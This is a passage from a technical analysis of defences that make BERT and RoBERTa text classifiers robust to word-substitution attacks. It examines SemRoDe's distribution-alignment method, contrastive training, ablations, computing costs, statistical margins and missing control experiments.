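Because the training labels are known, the simplest remedy is to compute the distance within each class:

loss = L(clean texts) + λ · Σ_k p_k · D(H_clean,k , H_attacked,k)

H_clean,k and H_attacked,k are the feature vectors of the clean and attacked texts with label k, and p_k is the share of class k. In the swapped example, the clean and attacked means are 2 apart within each class. If D is the squared distance between the means, the sum is 4 instead of zero.

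Some distances, such as Gaussian MMD, are zero only when two distributions are identical. If such a distance is zero between the clean and attacked representations of each class, the classifier has the same error rate on the clean and attacked texts of that class. This guarantee holds only for the distribution of attacked texts used in training, and a new attack can produce a different distribution.

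Matching classes leaves a smaller sample for each distance. A batch of 64 texts contains about 32 per class on MR but only about 16 on AG News, and if batches are random, the AG News count usually varies between 9 and 23. In the earlier example with standard normal vectors in 768 dimensions, two batches of 64 from the same distribution have an expected squared distance of 24 between their means. With 16 texts per batch, it rises to 96, almost as much as the 100 that a real shift of 10 units adds. Larger batches with fixed class proportions would reduce the problem, as would storing feature vectors from earlier batches.

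Song and colleagues added their class-centre term because even perfect alignment does not ensure that images with the same label end up together. They keep a running centre for each class, computed from clean and attacked images together, so the estimate does not depend on one batch. Their loss term for an image with logits z, correct class y and another class n is

softplus( ‖z − centre_y‖₁ − ‖z − centre_n‖₁ )

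where softplus(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ). The term is large when the image is closer to the wrong centre.

*Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a discriminator, a small four-layer network that reads image features. One output estimates whether an image is clean or attacked, and the encoder learns to make this difficult. The other predicts the class of each attacked image, and both the encoder and the discriminator learn to make this prediction accurate. After training, the discriminator is discarded and the ordinary classifier makes the predictions.

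This design does not fully rule out a swap. The discriminator's class output has its own weights and is trained only on attacked images. In the one-dimensional example, it could learn that values below zero mean "positive" while the ordinary classifier learned the opposite. Both would be right on their own training data, and the feature distributions would still be identical. The class output makes the encoder keep class information but doesn't force both classifiers to use the same rule.

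The method still improved accuracy under attack in practice. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD was 71.6%, compared with 49.0% for ordinary adversarial training on clean and attacked images, while clean accuracy was about the same (86.6% and 86.3%). On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose only from 27.9% to 29.4%, but clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 67.8%. Using Song and colleagues' settings, Hou and colleagues reached 73.8% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 58.1% for the earlier method.

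Hou and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two parts. Each part improved robustness, but using both worked best. Alignment without labels for the attacked images gave steadier gains across attacks than the class output did. This suggests that alignment can help a lot without class information, at least on images.

### Matching each text with its own original

A stricter approach compares each attacked text with the text it came from:

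pair loss = (1/n) Σ_i ‖h_i − h′_i‖²

Here h_i is the feature vector of the original and h′_i that of the attacked version. Each pair contributes directly, so there is no distribution to estimate and the number of texts per class does not matter. If the distance for every pair is zero, the overall and per-class distances are zero too, but the reverse is not true.

Pairwise matching also gives a guarantee for individual texts. With two classes, the sign of the score difference s(h) = (w₁ − w₂) · h + (b₁ − b₂) decides the label. Because the classification layer is linear, the distance from h to the decision boundary is

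r = |s(h)| / ‖w₁ − w₂‖

If an attack moves the feature vector by δ, the score difference changes by (w₁ − w₂) · δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most ‖w₁ − w₂‖ · ‖δ‖. When ‖δ‖ is smaller than r, the change is smaller than |s(h)|, so the score difference keeps its sign and the label stays the same. With more than two classes, r is the smallest distance to a boundary between the predicted class and another class.

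For example, if the score difference is 4 and ‖w₁ − w₂‖ is 2, the text's vector is 2 units from the boundary. An attack that moves the vector by 1.5 units cannot change the label, but one that moves it by 2.5 might, depending on the direction.

The guarantee covers only rewordings that someone has checked. Training on a few of a review's permitted versions does not limit how far the other versions move the vector. The loss is also an average, so it can be small even when some texts cross the boundary. Because the guarantee depends on the size of the shift relative to r, a model can lower the loss by shrinking all its feature vectors without becoming more robust.

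Both per-class and pairwise matching assume that the attacked text keeps the original's meaning. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad", both methods train the model to ignore a real change in meaning. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), a paper on making the text encoder of the image-and-text model CLIP more robust, cites an earlier finding that 56.5% of one study's attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. Partly for this reason, it focuses on attacks that alter single characters.

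### Contrastive training

Contrastive learning avoids the shrinking problem by pulling matching pairs together while pushing different texts apart. Meng and colleagues used it to prepare BERT before fine-tuning, without any labels. For a text i with altered version i′, their loss is

loss_i = −log [ exp(z_i · z′_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_i · z_k / τ) ]

A small extra network computes the vectors z from the feature vector h, and τ is a temperature. The sum runs over the altered version and a queue of texts from earlier batches. The queue held up to 65,536 entries in the tests. The loss doesn't use labels, so it also pushes apart texts of the same class.

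The altered version comes from an attack designed to make this loss as high as possible. The attack first computes the direction in which z should move and picks the word with the largest gradient. BERT then generates replacements, and a filter removes those whose counter-fitted vectors are too far from the original word's. The attack keeps the replacement that moves z furthest in that direction and repeats the process with another word. It is fast enough to run on every batch.

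Meng and colleagues then fine-tuned the prepared models either on clean texts alone or with adversarial training on new attacked texts in every batch. As a control, they tried contrastive training on texts translated into another language and back. The table gives TextFooler's success rate in percent, so lower is better.

| Training | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning only | 87.6 | 94.3 | 99.0 | 79.3 |
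| Contrastive with back-translation, then clean | 84.6 | 91.6 | 96.6 | 76.8 |
| Contrastive with attacked pairs, then clean | 80.7 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 74.5 |
| Adversarial training only | 25.1 | 52.4 | 75.3 | 16.5 |
| Contrastive with attacked pairs, then adversarial | 23.5 | 50.1 | 74.4 | 14.8 |

Contrastive training on attacked pairs helped on every dataset and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but adversarial training helped far more. Adding the contrastive stage to adversarial training lowered the attack success rate in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, usually by one to three percentage points.

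The distances between pairs follow the same order. On AG News, the average distance between a clean text and its attacked version fell from 2.4 to 1.8 with contrastive training and to 0.7 with adversarial training alone. Adversarial training brought the pairs closer together even though it had no alignment term, possibly because the contrastive stage ended before fine-tuning, which could have undone part of its effect. SemRoDe applies its distance term throughout fine-tuning.

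But small distances on a fixed set of examples don't guarantee robustness. On IMDB, adversarial training reduced the average pair distance from 3.0 to 0.6, but TextFooler still succeeded on 75.3% of the texts. Meng and colleagues measured the distances on examples that had fooled the undefended model, while TextFooler searched for new ones against each defended model. Their classifier also has an extra hidden layer, so the guarantee for linear layers doesn't apply to it exactly.

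Contrastive training can also work during fine-tuning and without attacked texts. In *Similarizing the Influence of Words with Contrastive Learning*, Zhan, Yang and colleagues (2023) make two shortened copies of each text, one without some of the words that most influence the prediction and one without some of the least influential words. Their loss, SIWCon, pulls the representations of the original and both copies together and pushes those of other texts away. This aims to stop the prediction from depending heavily on a few words, which a greedy attack would replace first.

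On MR, SIWCon raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 8.3% to 30.7%, averaged over five training runs, while clean accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. The gain was smaller on SST-2, from 12.3% to 19.3%, and on IMDB, from 5.7% to 10.3%. SemRoDe's gain on MR was slightly larger than SIWCon's, at 25 points compared with 22, but the two papers set up the attack differently.

Zhan and colleagues also found that ordinary adversarial training, with attacked versions of 10% of the training texts, raised accuracy on MR from 8.3% to 34.7%. When Formento and colleagues added a similar share of attacked texts, accuracy on the same dataset fell from 13.8% to 11.8%. If this method can work as well as Zhan and colleagues report, much of SemRoDe's advantage over it could come from a weak baseline.

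The gains from contrastive training also make SemRoDe's poor L2 result seem weaker as evidence against pairwise matching. The L2 distance may have compared unrelated texts, in which case the result doesn't test pairwise matching. Even if it compared each attacked text with its own original, it lacked the part of the contrastive loss that keeps different texts apart.

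## Generating the attacked texts and running the training

SemRoDe matches neither classes nor pairs, which keeps its training procedure short. Formento and colleagues attack a tenth of the training set once, store the results, and compare a batch of them with a batch of clean texts at every training step. With TextFooler as the attack, the procedure is as follows:

```
stored ← empty list
for each (x, y) in 10% of the training set:
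    x' ← TextFooler(f, x, y), with 50 candidates per word
    if f(x') ≠ y and similarity(x, x') ≥ 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.84:
        add x' to stored

freeze encoder layers 1 to 11
for 7 epochs on MR, or 3 epochs on AG News and SST-2:
    for each clean batch (X, Y):
        A ← batch from stored
        H_clean    ← average of encoder(X) over token positions
        H_attacked ← average of encoder(A) over token positions
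        loss ← cross-entropy(W · H_clean + b, Y)
               + λ · MMD(H_clean, H_attacked),  with λ = 1
        update encoder layer 12, W and b
```

Here f is the classifier, and W and b are the weights and constants of its final layer. A tenth of the training set is 850 texts on MR, 6,700 on SST-2 and 12,000 on AG News. The learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵.

### Details left open

Anyone who repeats the experiment has to make several choices that the description doesn't specify. In one place Formento and colleagues call 0.5 a minimum similarity, but it is the limit on the angle. A minimum similarity of 0.5 would reject almost nothing.

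They generate the attacked texts during the first epoch but don't say what state the model is in then. Attacking a classifier whose final layer is still random would make little sense, because it would get about half of the reviews wrong anyway. They probably started from a model that had already learned the task. They describe the first part of the loss as further fine-tuning, and they say that DSRM needed more epochs than the other methods because it was trained "from scratch".

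It is also unclear whether the 850 are all the texts attacked or only the successful attacks. TextFooler flips BERT's prediction on about 84% of the MR test texts that BERT classifies correctly, so attacking 850 texts would yield roughly 700 adversarial examples. The difference matters more when attacks often fail, as on AG News, where PWWS flips only 42% and 12,000 attempts would yield about 5,000 adversarial examples.

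Formento and colleagues pool the 128 token outputs into one feature vector, presumably by averaging. A 20-word review fills only about a fifth of those positions, and the rest is padding. If the average includes the padding, the words have less influence on the vector, and the distances between texts probably shrink.

Adding the attacked texts roughly doubles the training time, so each step seems to use as many attacked texts as clean ones. If so, the model trains on each of the 850 attacked texts about ten times per epoch and 70 times in total. Formento and colleagues don't give the batch size.

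### Generating once or every epoch

Formento and colleagues also tried generating new attacked texts at every epoch, using BERT on MR, and saw no significant improvement. They conclude that one round is enough, but list not generating fresh examples for every batch as a possible weakness. They give no figures for the comparison, and with one run per setting and 500 test texts, they could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

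Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tested the same choice more thoroughly, but without an alignment term. In the one-time version, which was ordinary data augmentation, they attacked an already trained model and added the attacked texts to the training data. In the repeated version, they attacked the current model at every step to generate half of each batch. They also tried random rewordings, which require no queries to the model.

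The table gives the percentage of test texts on which both TextFooler and the paper's own stronger search failed, averaged over three training runs. The model was BERT-base on the first two datasets and RoBERTa-large on BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| One random rewording per text | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
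| Twelve random rewordings per text | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 |
| TextFooler, once | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 |
| TextFooler, at every step | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 |

Repeating the attack added only half a point on SST-2, which agrees with the result on MR, but more than 18 points on IMDB. Ivgi and Berant estimated that their strict rules permitted only about 28 versions of an average SST-2 text, but around 2 × 10⁶⁴ of an IMDB review. One round of attacks can therefore cover a fair share of the versions of an SST-2 text, but almost none of the versions of an IMDB review.

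MR's texts are short, like SST-2's, but SemRoDe's looser limits allow many more attacked versions of each text. A 20-word review has up to 6 × 10¹⁴ versions before the similarity filter. Fresh attacks could therefore have found many new examples, so their failure to help must have another explanation. Aligning two distributions may require only a representative sample of attacked texts, as Formento and colleagues suggest. Alternatively, the old examples may stay relevant because most of the model's layers are frozen and it changes little between epochs. Repeating the comparison on IMDB, with and without frozen layers, would help to separate these explanations.

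Twelve random rewordings per text also worked better than one round of TextFooler on all three datasets. The search for damaging words may therefore contribute less to one-time training than the computation it requires would suggest. Nobody seems to have tried random rewordings in SemRoDe's distance term.

### The weight on the distance

Formento and colleagues varied λ for BERT on MR and attacked each model with TextFooler:

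| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 86.0 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 85.6 |
| Accuracy under attack (%) | 13.8 | 31.8 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 31.8 |

The results for λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 differ by one text out of 500. The main results give 39.0% for what appears to be the same setting as λ = 1 here, so repeated measurements differ by more than one text. Variation between training runs is probably larger. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa three times with each of several defences. For FreeLB++ and InfoBERT, they report spreads of 0.5 to 2.2 points in accuracy under TextFooler.

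The fall from 39.4% to 31.8% at λ = 10 amounts to 38 texts, which is harder to attribute to chance. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so the classification loss still works on clean texts. A strong distance term may instead pull attacked texts towards the wrong class or move the features closer together, but the ablation doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Formento and colleagues describe no separate validation set for choosing λ. If they chose it on the test texts, the reported result is slightly too favourable. But this can't explain SemRoDe's lead, because under TextFooler on MR even the worst non-zero settings of λ reach 31.8%, while DSRM, the best of the other defences, reaches 20.0%.

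The best value of λ may not carry over to another implementation. The MMD² estimate with a Gaussian kernel cannot exceed 2, while the squared gap between the means has no upper limit and grows with the size of the features. It is uncertain which one Formento and colleagues used, so λ = 1 is a starting point for a new search.

### Computing cost

Formento and colleagues timed each method on MR with seven epochs of training:

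| Method | Generating texts | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 365 | 365 |
| TextFooler, data augmentation | 494 | 396 | 890 |
| TextFooler, separate loss term | 473 | 691 | 1,164 |
| SemRoDe with MMD | 537 | 694 | 1,231 |
| A2T | 2,655 | 670 | 3,325 |
| DSRM | – | 883 | 883 |
| FreeLB++ | – | 4,648 | 4,648 |
| InfoBERT | – | 5,404 | 5,404 |

They don't state the unit, but it is almost certainly seconds. Seven epochs on MR amount to 59,500 texts, so if the unit is seconds, ordinary fine-tuning processed about 163 texts per second, a plausible speed for BERT-base on one of the V100 graphics cards they used. If the unit were minutes, the speed would be fewer than three texts per second.

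On these figures, SemRoDe takes about 3.4 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and about a quarter as long as FreeLB++ or InfoBERT. It is faster than those two mostly because it generates the attacked texts only once. If it generated them in all seven epochs, generation would take about 3,760 seconds and the whole run about 4,450, nearly as long as FreeLB++.

Generation also becomes slow on larger datasets. At the MR rate of 0.63 seconds per text, attacking 12,000 AG News items would take more than two hours. The actual time would be longer because these items are about twice as long and need more queries.

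The timings for some of the other methods need care:

- **DSRM** looks cheaper than SemRoDe, but Formento and colleagues trained it on MR for 50 epochs and kept the best model. At 883 seconds for seven epochs, 50 would take about 6,300. The 883 can't already cover all 50, since each epoch would then be three times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning.
- **FreeLB++** looks too fast. Formento and colleagues describe 30 gradient steps per update, so it should have taken about 30 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning instead of 13. The timed version may have used fewer steps.
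- **A2T** spent longer on generation than TextFooler because it attacks new texts before each epoch. If it attacked 20% of the training set in six of the seven epochs, as its original design implies, it spent about 0.26 seconds per text, less than half of TextFooler's time.

Random rewordings don't require querying the model, but they still slow training by adding more texts. On IMDB, Ivgi and Berant found that training with twelve random versions of each text took 11.5 times as long as the baseline. With one round of TextFooler it took 56 times as long, and with attacks at every step, 58 times. The difference between the last two was small because the single round had already attacked every training text. SemRoDe attacks only a tenth of its training texts.

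### The frozen layers

In the settings they list, Formento and colleagues freeze the first 11 of the encoder's 12 layers for the MMD runs and leave all layers trainable for the baselines. They explain that the frozen layers serve as a feature extractor, so training can focus on aligning the high-level features. One BERT-base layer has about 7.1 million parameters, so if the word vectors are frozen too, SemRoDe changes only about 6% of the model.

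The comparison with the baselines therefore changes two things at once. For BERT on MR under TextFooler, the reported accuracies are:

| Layers trained | Clean texts only | With a classification loss on attacked texts | With MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.8 | 18.4 | not reported |
| Only the last | not reported | not reported | 39.0 |

The λ test doesn't isolate the effect of freezing layers, because its λ = 0 column repeats the figures for the ordinary baseline, in which every layer was trainable. Accuracy under attack rises by 18 points between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1, but by less than eight points between 0.1 and the best setting. Some of the 18-point rise could come from freezing the layers.

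Other work makes this plausible. Raman and colleagues changed only how the model makes its prediction. They added a phrase such as "This movie is" followed by a blank, and trained RoBERTa to fill the blank with a word that stands for the class, which avoids adding new, randomly initialised layers. Without adversarial training, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on SST-2, from 42.9% to 51.5% on AG News and from 28.2% to 42.9% on BoolQ. All three accuracies are higher than FreeLB++'s in the same comparison.

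Further fine-tuning can also make a model easier to attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) compares ten pairs of models before and after fine-tuning, using six attacks and four datasets. In the eight pairs with BERT's architecture, robustness fell by 16.84% on average. It rose in the two pairs that used ELECTRA, a different pre-trained model. Freezing most of BERT might prevent some of the loss in robustness.

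But training few parameters doesn't make a model robust by itself. *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (Yang and Liu, 2022) found that prefix-tuning, which trains a small added prefix in place of the whole model, remains vulnerable to attacks on the text. Frozen layers can also help an attacker who has a copy of the public pre-trained model. One attack in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) relies on BERT's output vectors, and retraining the early layers makes the attack harder because those vectors change. But in that test, retraining at a high learning rate also lowered the classifier's accuracy at detecting fake news from 92% to 70%.

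Freezing might also explain why SemRoDe loses so little clean accuracy, though it was probably unnecessary for this on MR. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB was 93.1% after standard fine-tuning and 74.6% after a basic form of adversarial fine-tuning. Formento and colleagues saw no such loss on MR when they added a classification loss on attacked texts with all layers trainable.

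The λ test still gives some evidence for the alignment term. If all the runs with a non-zero λ froze the same layers, freezing can't explain why accuracy rose from 31.8% at λ = 0.1 to 39.6% at λ = 0.5. The distance term would then account for at least 7.8 of the roughly 25 points that SemRoDe gains. The model with the L2 distance reached only 8.0%. If it also had frozen layers, freezing alone doesn't guarantee robustness, but Formento and colleagues don't list the settings for that run.

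The timings also cast doubt on which layers were frozen. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so skipping it for 11 of 12 layers should cut training time by around 60%. Training with MMD should have taken about 270 seconds, plus a little time to compute the distance. It took 694 seconds, almost exactly as long as ordinary adversarial training with every layer trainable. Either the timed run didn't freeze the layers, or the code computed gradients that it didn't use.

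SemRoDe may also differ from its RoBERTa baselines in the classification layer. It uses a single linear layer, while the usual RoBERTa classifier has an additional 768 × 768 layer with random starting weights. Raman and colleagues found that removing the additional layer made ordinarily fine-tuned models considerably more robust. Formento and colleagues don't say whether their RoBERTa baselines had it.

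### The missing control runs

Five additional runs would separate the effect of the alignment term from the rest of the set-up:

1. **Frozen layers, clean texts only.** This is the most important one, because it measures what freezing does alone.
2. **Frozen layers, with a classification loss on the attacked texts.** Comparing this run with SemRoDe would show whether the distance makes better use of the same 850 texts than their labels do.
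3. **MMD with all layers trainable.** If accuracy under attack stays near 39%, the alignment term doesn't depend on freezing.
4. **MMD between clean texts and random rewordings.** Nguyen and Luu found that random synonym swaps barely moved IMDB reviews away from the clean ones. If the same holds on MR, there is little distance to remove, so a large gain would have to come from something other than closing the gap.
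5. **MMD between two batches of clean texts.** The true distance is zero here, so any gain would come from a side effect, such as the features becoming more alike.

At SemRoDe's reported speed, three runs of each would take about three hours on one graphics card, plus the time to attack the finished models. The first three would also be useful to run on AG News, where plain adversarial training with TextFooler raises BERT's accuracy under that attack from 30.4% to 58.4%. SemRoDe reaches 69.4%, which leaves a much smaller gain for alignment and freezing to account for than on MR.

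### Signs that training has failed

Clean accuracy hardly changed in the λ test, so it is a poor indicator of failed alignment. A developer tuning λ therefore needs to attack each model on validation texts. If accuracy under attack falls as λ rises while clean accuracy stays the same, λ is too high.

There is a more serious failure in the AG News results. Formento and colleagues trained BERT with MMD on texts that PWWS had altered. Its clean accuracy was 96.2%, the same as the undefended model's, but its accuracy under the same attack was only 45.0%, compared with 56.2% for the undefended model. RoBERTa trained in the same way reached 72.4% under PWWS, and BERT did well when trained on texts from each of the other three attacks. Formento and colleagues don't discuss the exception. It could be one bad training run, and repeating it with a few different random seeds would show whether it is.

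Optimal transport can also fail by becoming unstable, a problem that Formento and colleagues mention but don't describe. Likely signs are a distance or classification loss that jumps from step to step, and large differences between seeds in accuracy under attack. Larger batches or a higher temperature in the Sinkhorn loop would be reasonable first remedies.

A falling distance can also be misleading, because the model may bring the stored texts closer to the clean ones without becoming more robust. Three measurements help to find the cause:

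- If a new attack on the current model produces texts that lie much further from the clean ones than the stored texts do, the model has adapted to the stored texts.
- If the distance between two clean batches falls at the same rate, the features are probably shrinking.
- If the overall distance falls while the distance within each class stays large, the model is aligning attacked texts with the wrong class.

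The other defences were also difficult to train. InfoBERT didn't become robust with its original inner learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so Formento and colleagues raised the rate to 0.1 and used 15 gradient steps for BERT on MR. DSRM's original limit on the loss brought no improvement under attack, so they raised it to 50 on SST-2 and AG News, which in effect removed it. This made the method ineffective on MR, where they chose 0.5 instead. These changes make it less likely that SemRoDe's advantage comes from poorly tuned baselines. They also show how much these methods depend on their settings, and Formento and colleagues don't report how many settings they tried for each method.

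## Testing on attacks not used in training

SemRoDe trains on texts from one attack, but an attacker can use a different one against the trained classifier. Formento and colleagues claim that alignment also helps the model with "unseen" adversarial examples. An attack can be unseen because it uses new candidate words, a new search method or a new kind of alteration, and a defence that handles one of these may not handle the others.

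### What can be new about an attack

If a defender trains on swaps from counter-fitted word vectors, an attacker who takes synonyms from WordNet will insert many words that the training didn't cover. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang et al., 2023) reports that its method generalises to "unseen substitutions", meaning new words. The paper is about certified defences, which prove for a given text that no combination of listed substitutes changes the label. On IMDB, the method raised certified accuracy from 76.73% to 84.78%. These proofs cover only the listed substitutes, so a researcher still has to test the model on other words.

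An attacker can also keep the same candidates and search through them differently. TextFooler ranks the words once and then works down the list. *TextAttack* (2020) describes several alternatives:

- Plain greedy search has no ranking. At every step it tries all the available swaps in the whole text and keeps the best one.
- Beam search keeps the best b altered texts at each step and continues from all of them. With b = 1 it is the same as plain greedy search.
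- Genetic algorithms and particle swarm optimisation maintain a whole population of altered texts and improve it over many rounds.

Finally, the attacker may misspell words instead of swapping them. Inserting a letter into "juicy" makes the tokenizer split it into unfamiliar fragments, although a person can still read it.

### Training on one attack and testing on four

SemRoDe's main experiment changes only the candidate words. Formento and colleagues generated training texts with each of four attacks, trained a separate model on each set, and attacked every model with all four. The table gives BERT's accuracy under attack on MR, in percent.

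| Training | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| Best other defence | 31.4 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| SemRoDe on PWWS texts | 37.0 | 45.8 | 38.2 | 28.2 |
| SemRoDe on BERT-Attack texts | 38.2 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 29.4 |
| SemRoDe on TextFooler texts | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |
| SemRoDe on TextBugger texts | 37.4 | 47.6 | 39.4 | 28.8 |

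Apart from SemRoDe, the best defence is InfoBERT under PWWS and BERT-Attack, and DSRM under TextFooler and TextBugger. Neither trains on attacked texts, so the fairest comparison is with a SemRoDe model that wasn't trained on the test attack. Under TextFooler, the SemRoDe model trained on PWWS texts reaches 38.2%, compared with 20.0% for DSRM.

On average, SemRoDe models do no better against the attack that supplied their training texts than against other attacks. Average accuracy is 37.9% in both cases.

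Formento and colleagues attribute this result to alignment. They suggest that all four attacks push texts into the same region of feature space, so closing the gap between clean and attacked texts for one attack also closes it for the others. But the result would look the same if the gain came mostly from something other than the attacked texts, such as freezing most of the encoder.

### How much 500 texts can show

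An accuracy p measured on n texts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). For the model trained and tested on TextFooler, this is

√(0.39 × 0.61 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, so it runs from about 34.7% to 43.3%.

The undefended model's 13.8% has a standard error of 1.5 points. The two errors combine to √(2.2² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.7, so SemRoDe's gain is 25.2 points, give or take 5.2. The choice of test texts can't explain a gain of this size.

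The results don't establish a ranking among the training attacks. Under TextFooler, training on TextFooler texts beats training on PWWS texts by 0.8 points, or four texts out of 500. The margin of error is six points either way if the two results are treated as independent. Comparing the models text by text would be more precise, since both face the same texts, but even that couldn't establish a difference. In the strongest case, the models would disagree on only four texts, all favouring the same model, and chance would still produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. The largest spread in any column, three points under BERT-Attack, is also within the margin of error.

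Using all of MR's roughly 1,000 test texts would narrow the interval at 39% only to three points either way. Measuring a difference between two models to within two points would take about 4,600 texts, again assuming the results are independent.

These intervals also leave out the variation between training runs. Formento and colleagues used one seed, 765, for training and attacks, and another, 42, for sampling and shuffling the data. Fixing the seeds makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how much the result would change with a different seed.

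### SST-2, AG News and RoBERTa

The next table gives accuracy under TextFooler for all six combinations of model and dataset. The last four columns are for SemRoDe models, each labelled with the attack used to produce its training texts.

| Model and dataset | No defence | Best other defence | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MR | 13.8 | 20.0 | 38.2 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 39.0 |
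| BERT, SST-2 | 11.4 | 27.4 | 43.8 | 49.0 | 32.6 | 40.2 |
| BERT, AG News | 30.4 | 58.4 | 35.0 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
| RoBERTa, MR | 12.0 | 25.2 | 55.4 | 46.2* | 55.6 | 54.8 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 14.2 | 34.0 | 50.2 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 32.2 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 70.8* | 61.4 | 61.2 |

The two results with an asterisk are probably in the wrong column. The TextFooler and TextBugger results for these models appear to be swapped, judging by the other SemRoDe models in the same set-up. If so, the correct values are 56.4% on MR and 61.6% on AG News.

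On MR, RoBERTa gains about 43 points, compared with 25 for BERT. The gains on SST-2 are also large, but there they seem to depend on the attack used in training. The BERT model trained on TextBugger texts is the weakest of the four SemRoDe models under every attack. Even under TextBugger it reaches only 18.6%, while the model trained on BERT-Attack texts reaches 33.2%.

TextBugger's GloVe candidates include antonyms, so some of its attacked texts may have changed meaning, and aligning those with the originals could harm the model. But training on the same kind of text didn't cause this problem on MR, or for RoBERTa on SST-2. An unlucky training run is at least as likely an explanation.

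### The failed run on AG News

The worst result is for BERT on AG News after training on PWWS texts. Its accuracy under PWWS is 45.0%, 11.2 points below the undefended model's. The margin of error is about six points, so the choice of test texts is unlikely to explain the gap. Against the other attacks, the trained model wasn't much better than the undefended one. It reached 44.4% versus 45.8% under BERT-Attack, 35.0% versus 30.4% under TextFooler, and 43.2% versus 41.4% under TextBugger.

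This was the only failure among the 24 SemRoDe models in the main experiments. That result is compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.1% and 21%, so a developer can't assume that a given run has worked.

This model's reported clean accuracy is also inconsistent, at 96.2% in the tests with three attacks and 95.6% in the test with TextBugger. A model has only one clean accuracy on a given set of 500 texts, so Formento and colleagues may have combined results from different models or test samples. A few other rows have smaller differences of the same kind.

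If the failed run froze the same layers as the others, it gained almost nothing despite any benefit from freezing, so freezing alone would not explain SemRoDe's success on AG News well. This is an inference, because Formento and colleagues list the frozen layers only for the runs with TextFooler texts.

### Where alignment helps most on AG News

On AG News, the strongest other defence against TextFooler is ordinary training with a classification loss on TextFooler texts. It is a good baseline for judging SemRoDe's alignment term because both methods train on the same kind of attacked text. The table shows SemRoDe's lead in percentage points when both train on TextFooler texts.

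| Model | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 11.0 | 5.8 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 1.2 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 10.0 |
| BERT, MR | 20.6 | 12.0 | 10.4 | 20.6 |

With RoBERTa on AG News, alignment makes almost no difference under TextFooler, the attack used in training, but clearly helps against BERT-Attack and TextBugger. This agrees with the image experiments by Song and colleagues, in which alignment mattered mainly for attacks the network hadn't trained on. On MR, however, alignment helps just as much against TextFooler as against the other attacks.

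SemRoDe's lead also shrinks on AG News under PWWS. FreeLB++ reaches 73.8% with BERT, compared with 75.4% to 77.0% for the three SemRoDe models that trained successfully. The largest difference is 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about five points.

### How much the candidate words overlap

The transfer between attacks would be less interesting if the attacks all used the same words. To check this, Formento and colleagues compared the candidate lists for each word with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one:

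J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average index ranges from 1.6% (counter-fitted vectors and WordNet) to 10.4% (counter-fitted vectors and GloVe). Two lists of 50 words that share s words have an index of s / (100 − s), so 10.4% means about nine shared words out of 50, and 1.6% means fewer than two.

The index understates the overlap when one list is much shorter than the other. If WordNet lists only eight synonyms for a word, and all eight are among the 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors, the index is only 8/50, or 16%. The comparison also covers all potential substitutes, including those the similarity filter would remove. Substitutes that pass the filter are more likely to be real synonyms, so the swaps that attacks make may overlap more.

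Their abstract also describes the overlap between the vocabularies as minimal, but by their own figures, 95.8% of the 65,713 words with counter-fitted vectors are also in GloVe's vocabulary. The two sources give these shared words different neighbours.

Even so, shared candidate words don't seem to explain the transfer. If they did, training on TextBugger texts would help most against TextFooler, because TextBugger's GloVe vectors have the largest overlap with TextFooler's counter-fitted vectors. But on MR it helps about as much as training on PWWS texts, and on SST-2 with BERT it helps least. Apart from the failed run, SemRoDe therefore seems to generalise to new candidate words.

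The four attacks still share the same greedy search, similarity filter and limits, any of which an attacker could change.

### Changing the search method

Formento and colleagues ran further attacks on BERT and MR to test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and adapts. The table compares an undefended model, a model trained with a classification loss on TextFooler texts, and SemRoDe trained on TextFooler texts.

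| Attack | No defence | Classification loss | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy search | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.4 |
| Beam search | 15.6 | 23.6 | 28.2 |
| Character insertions | 48.0 | 45.8 | 58.8 |
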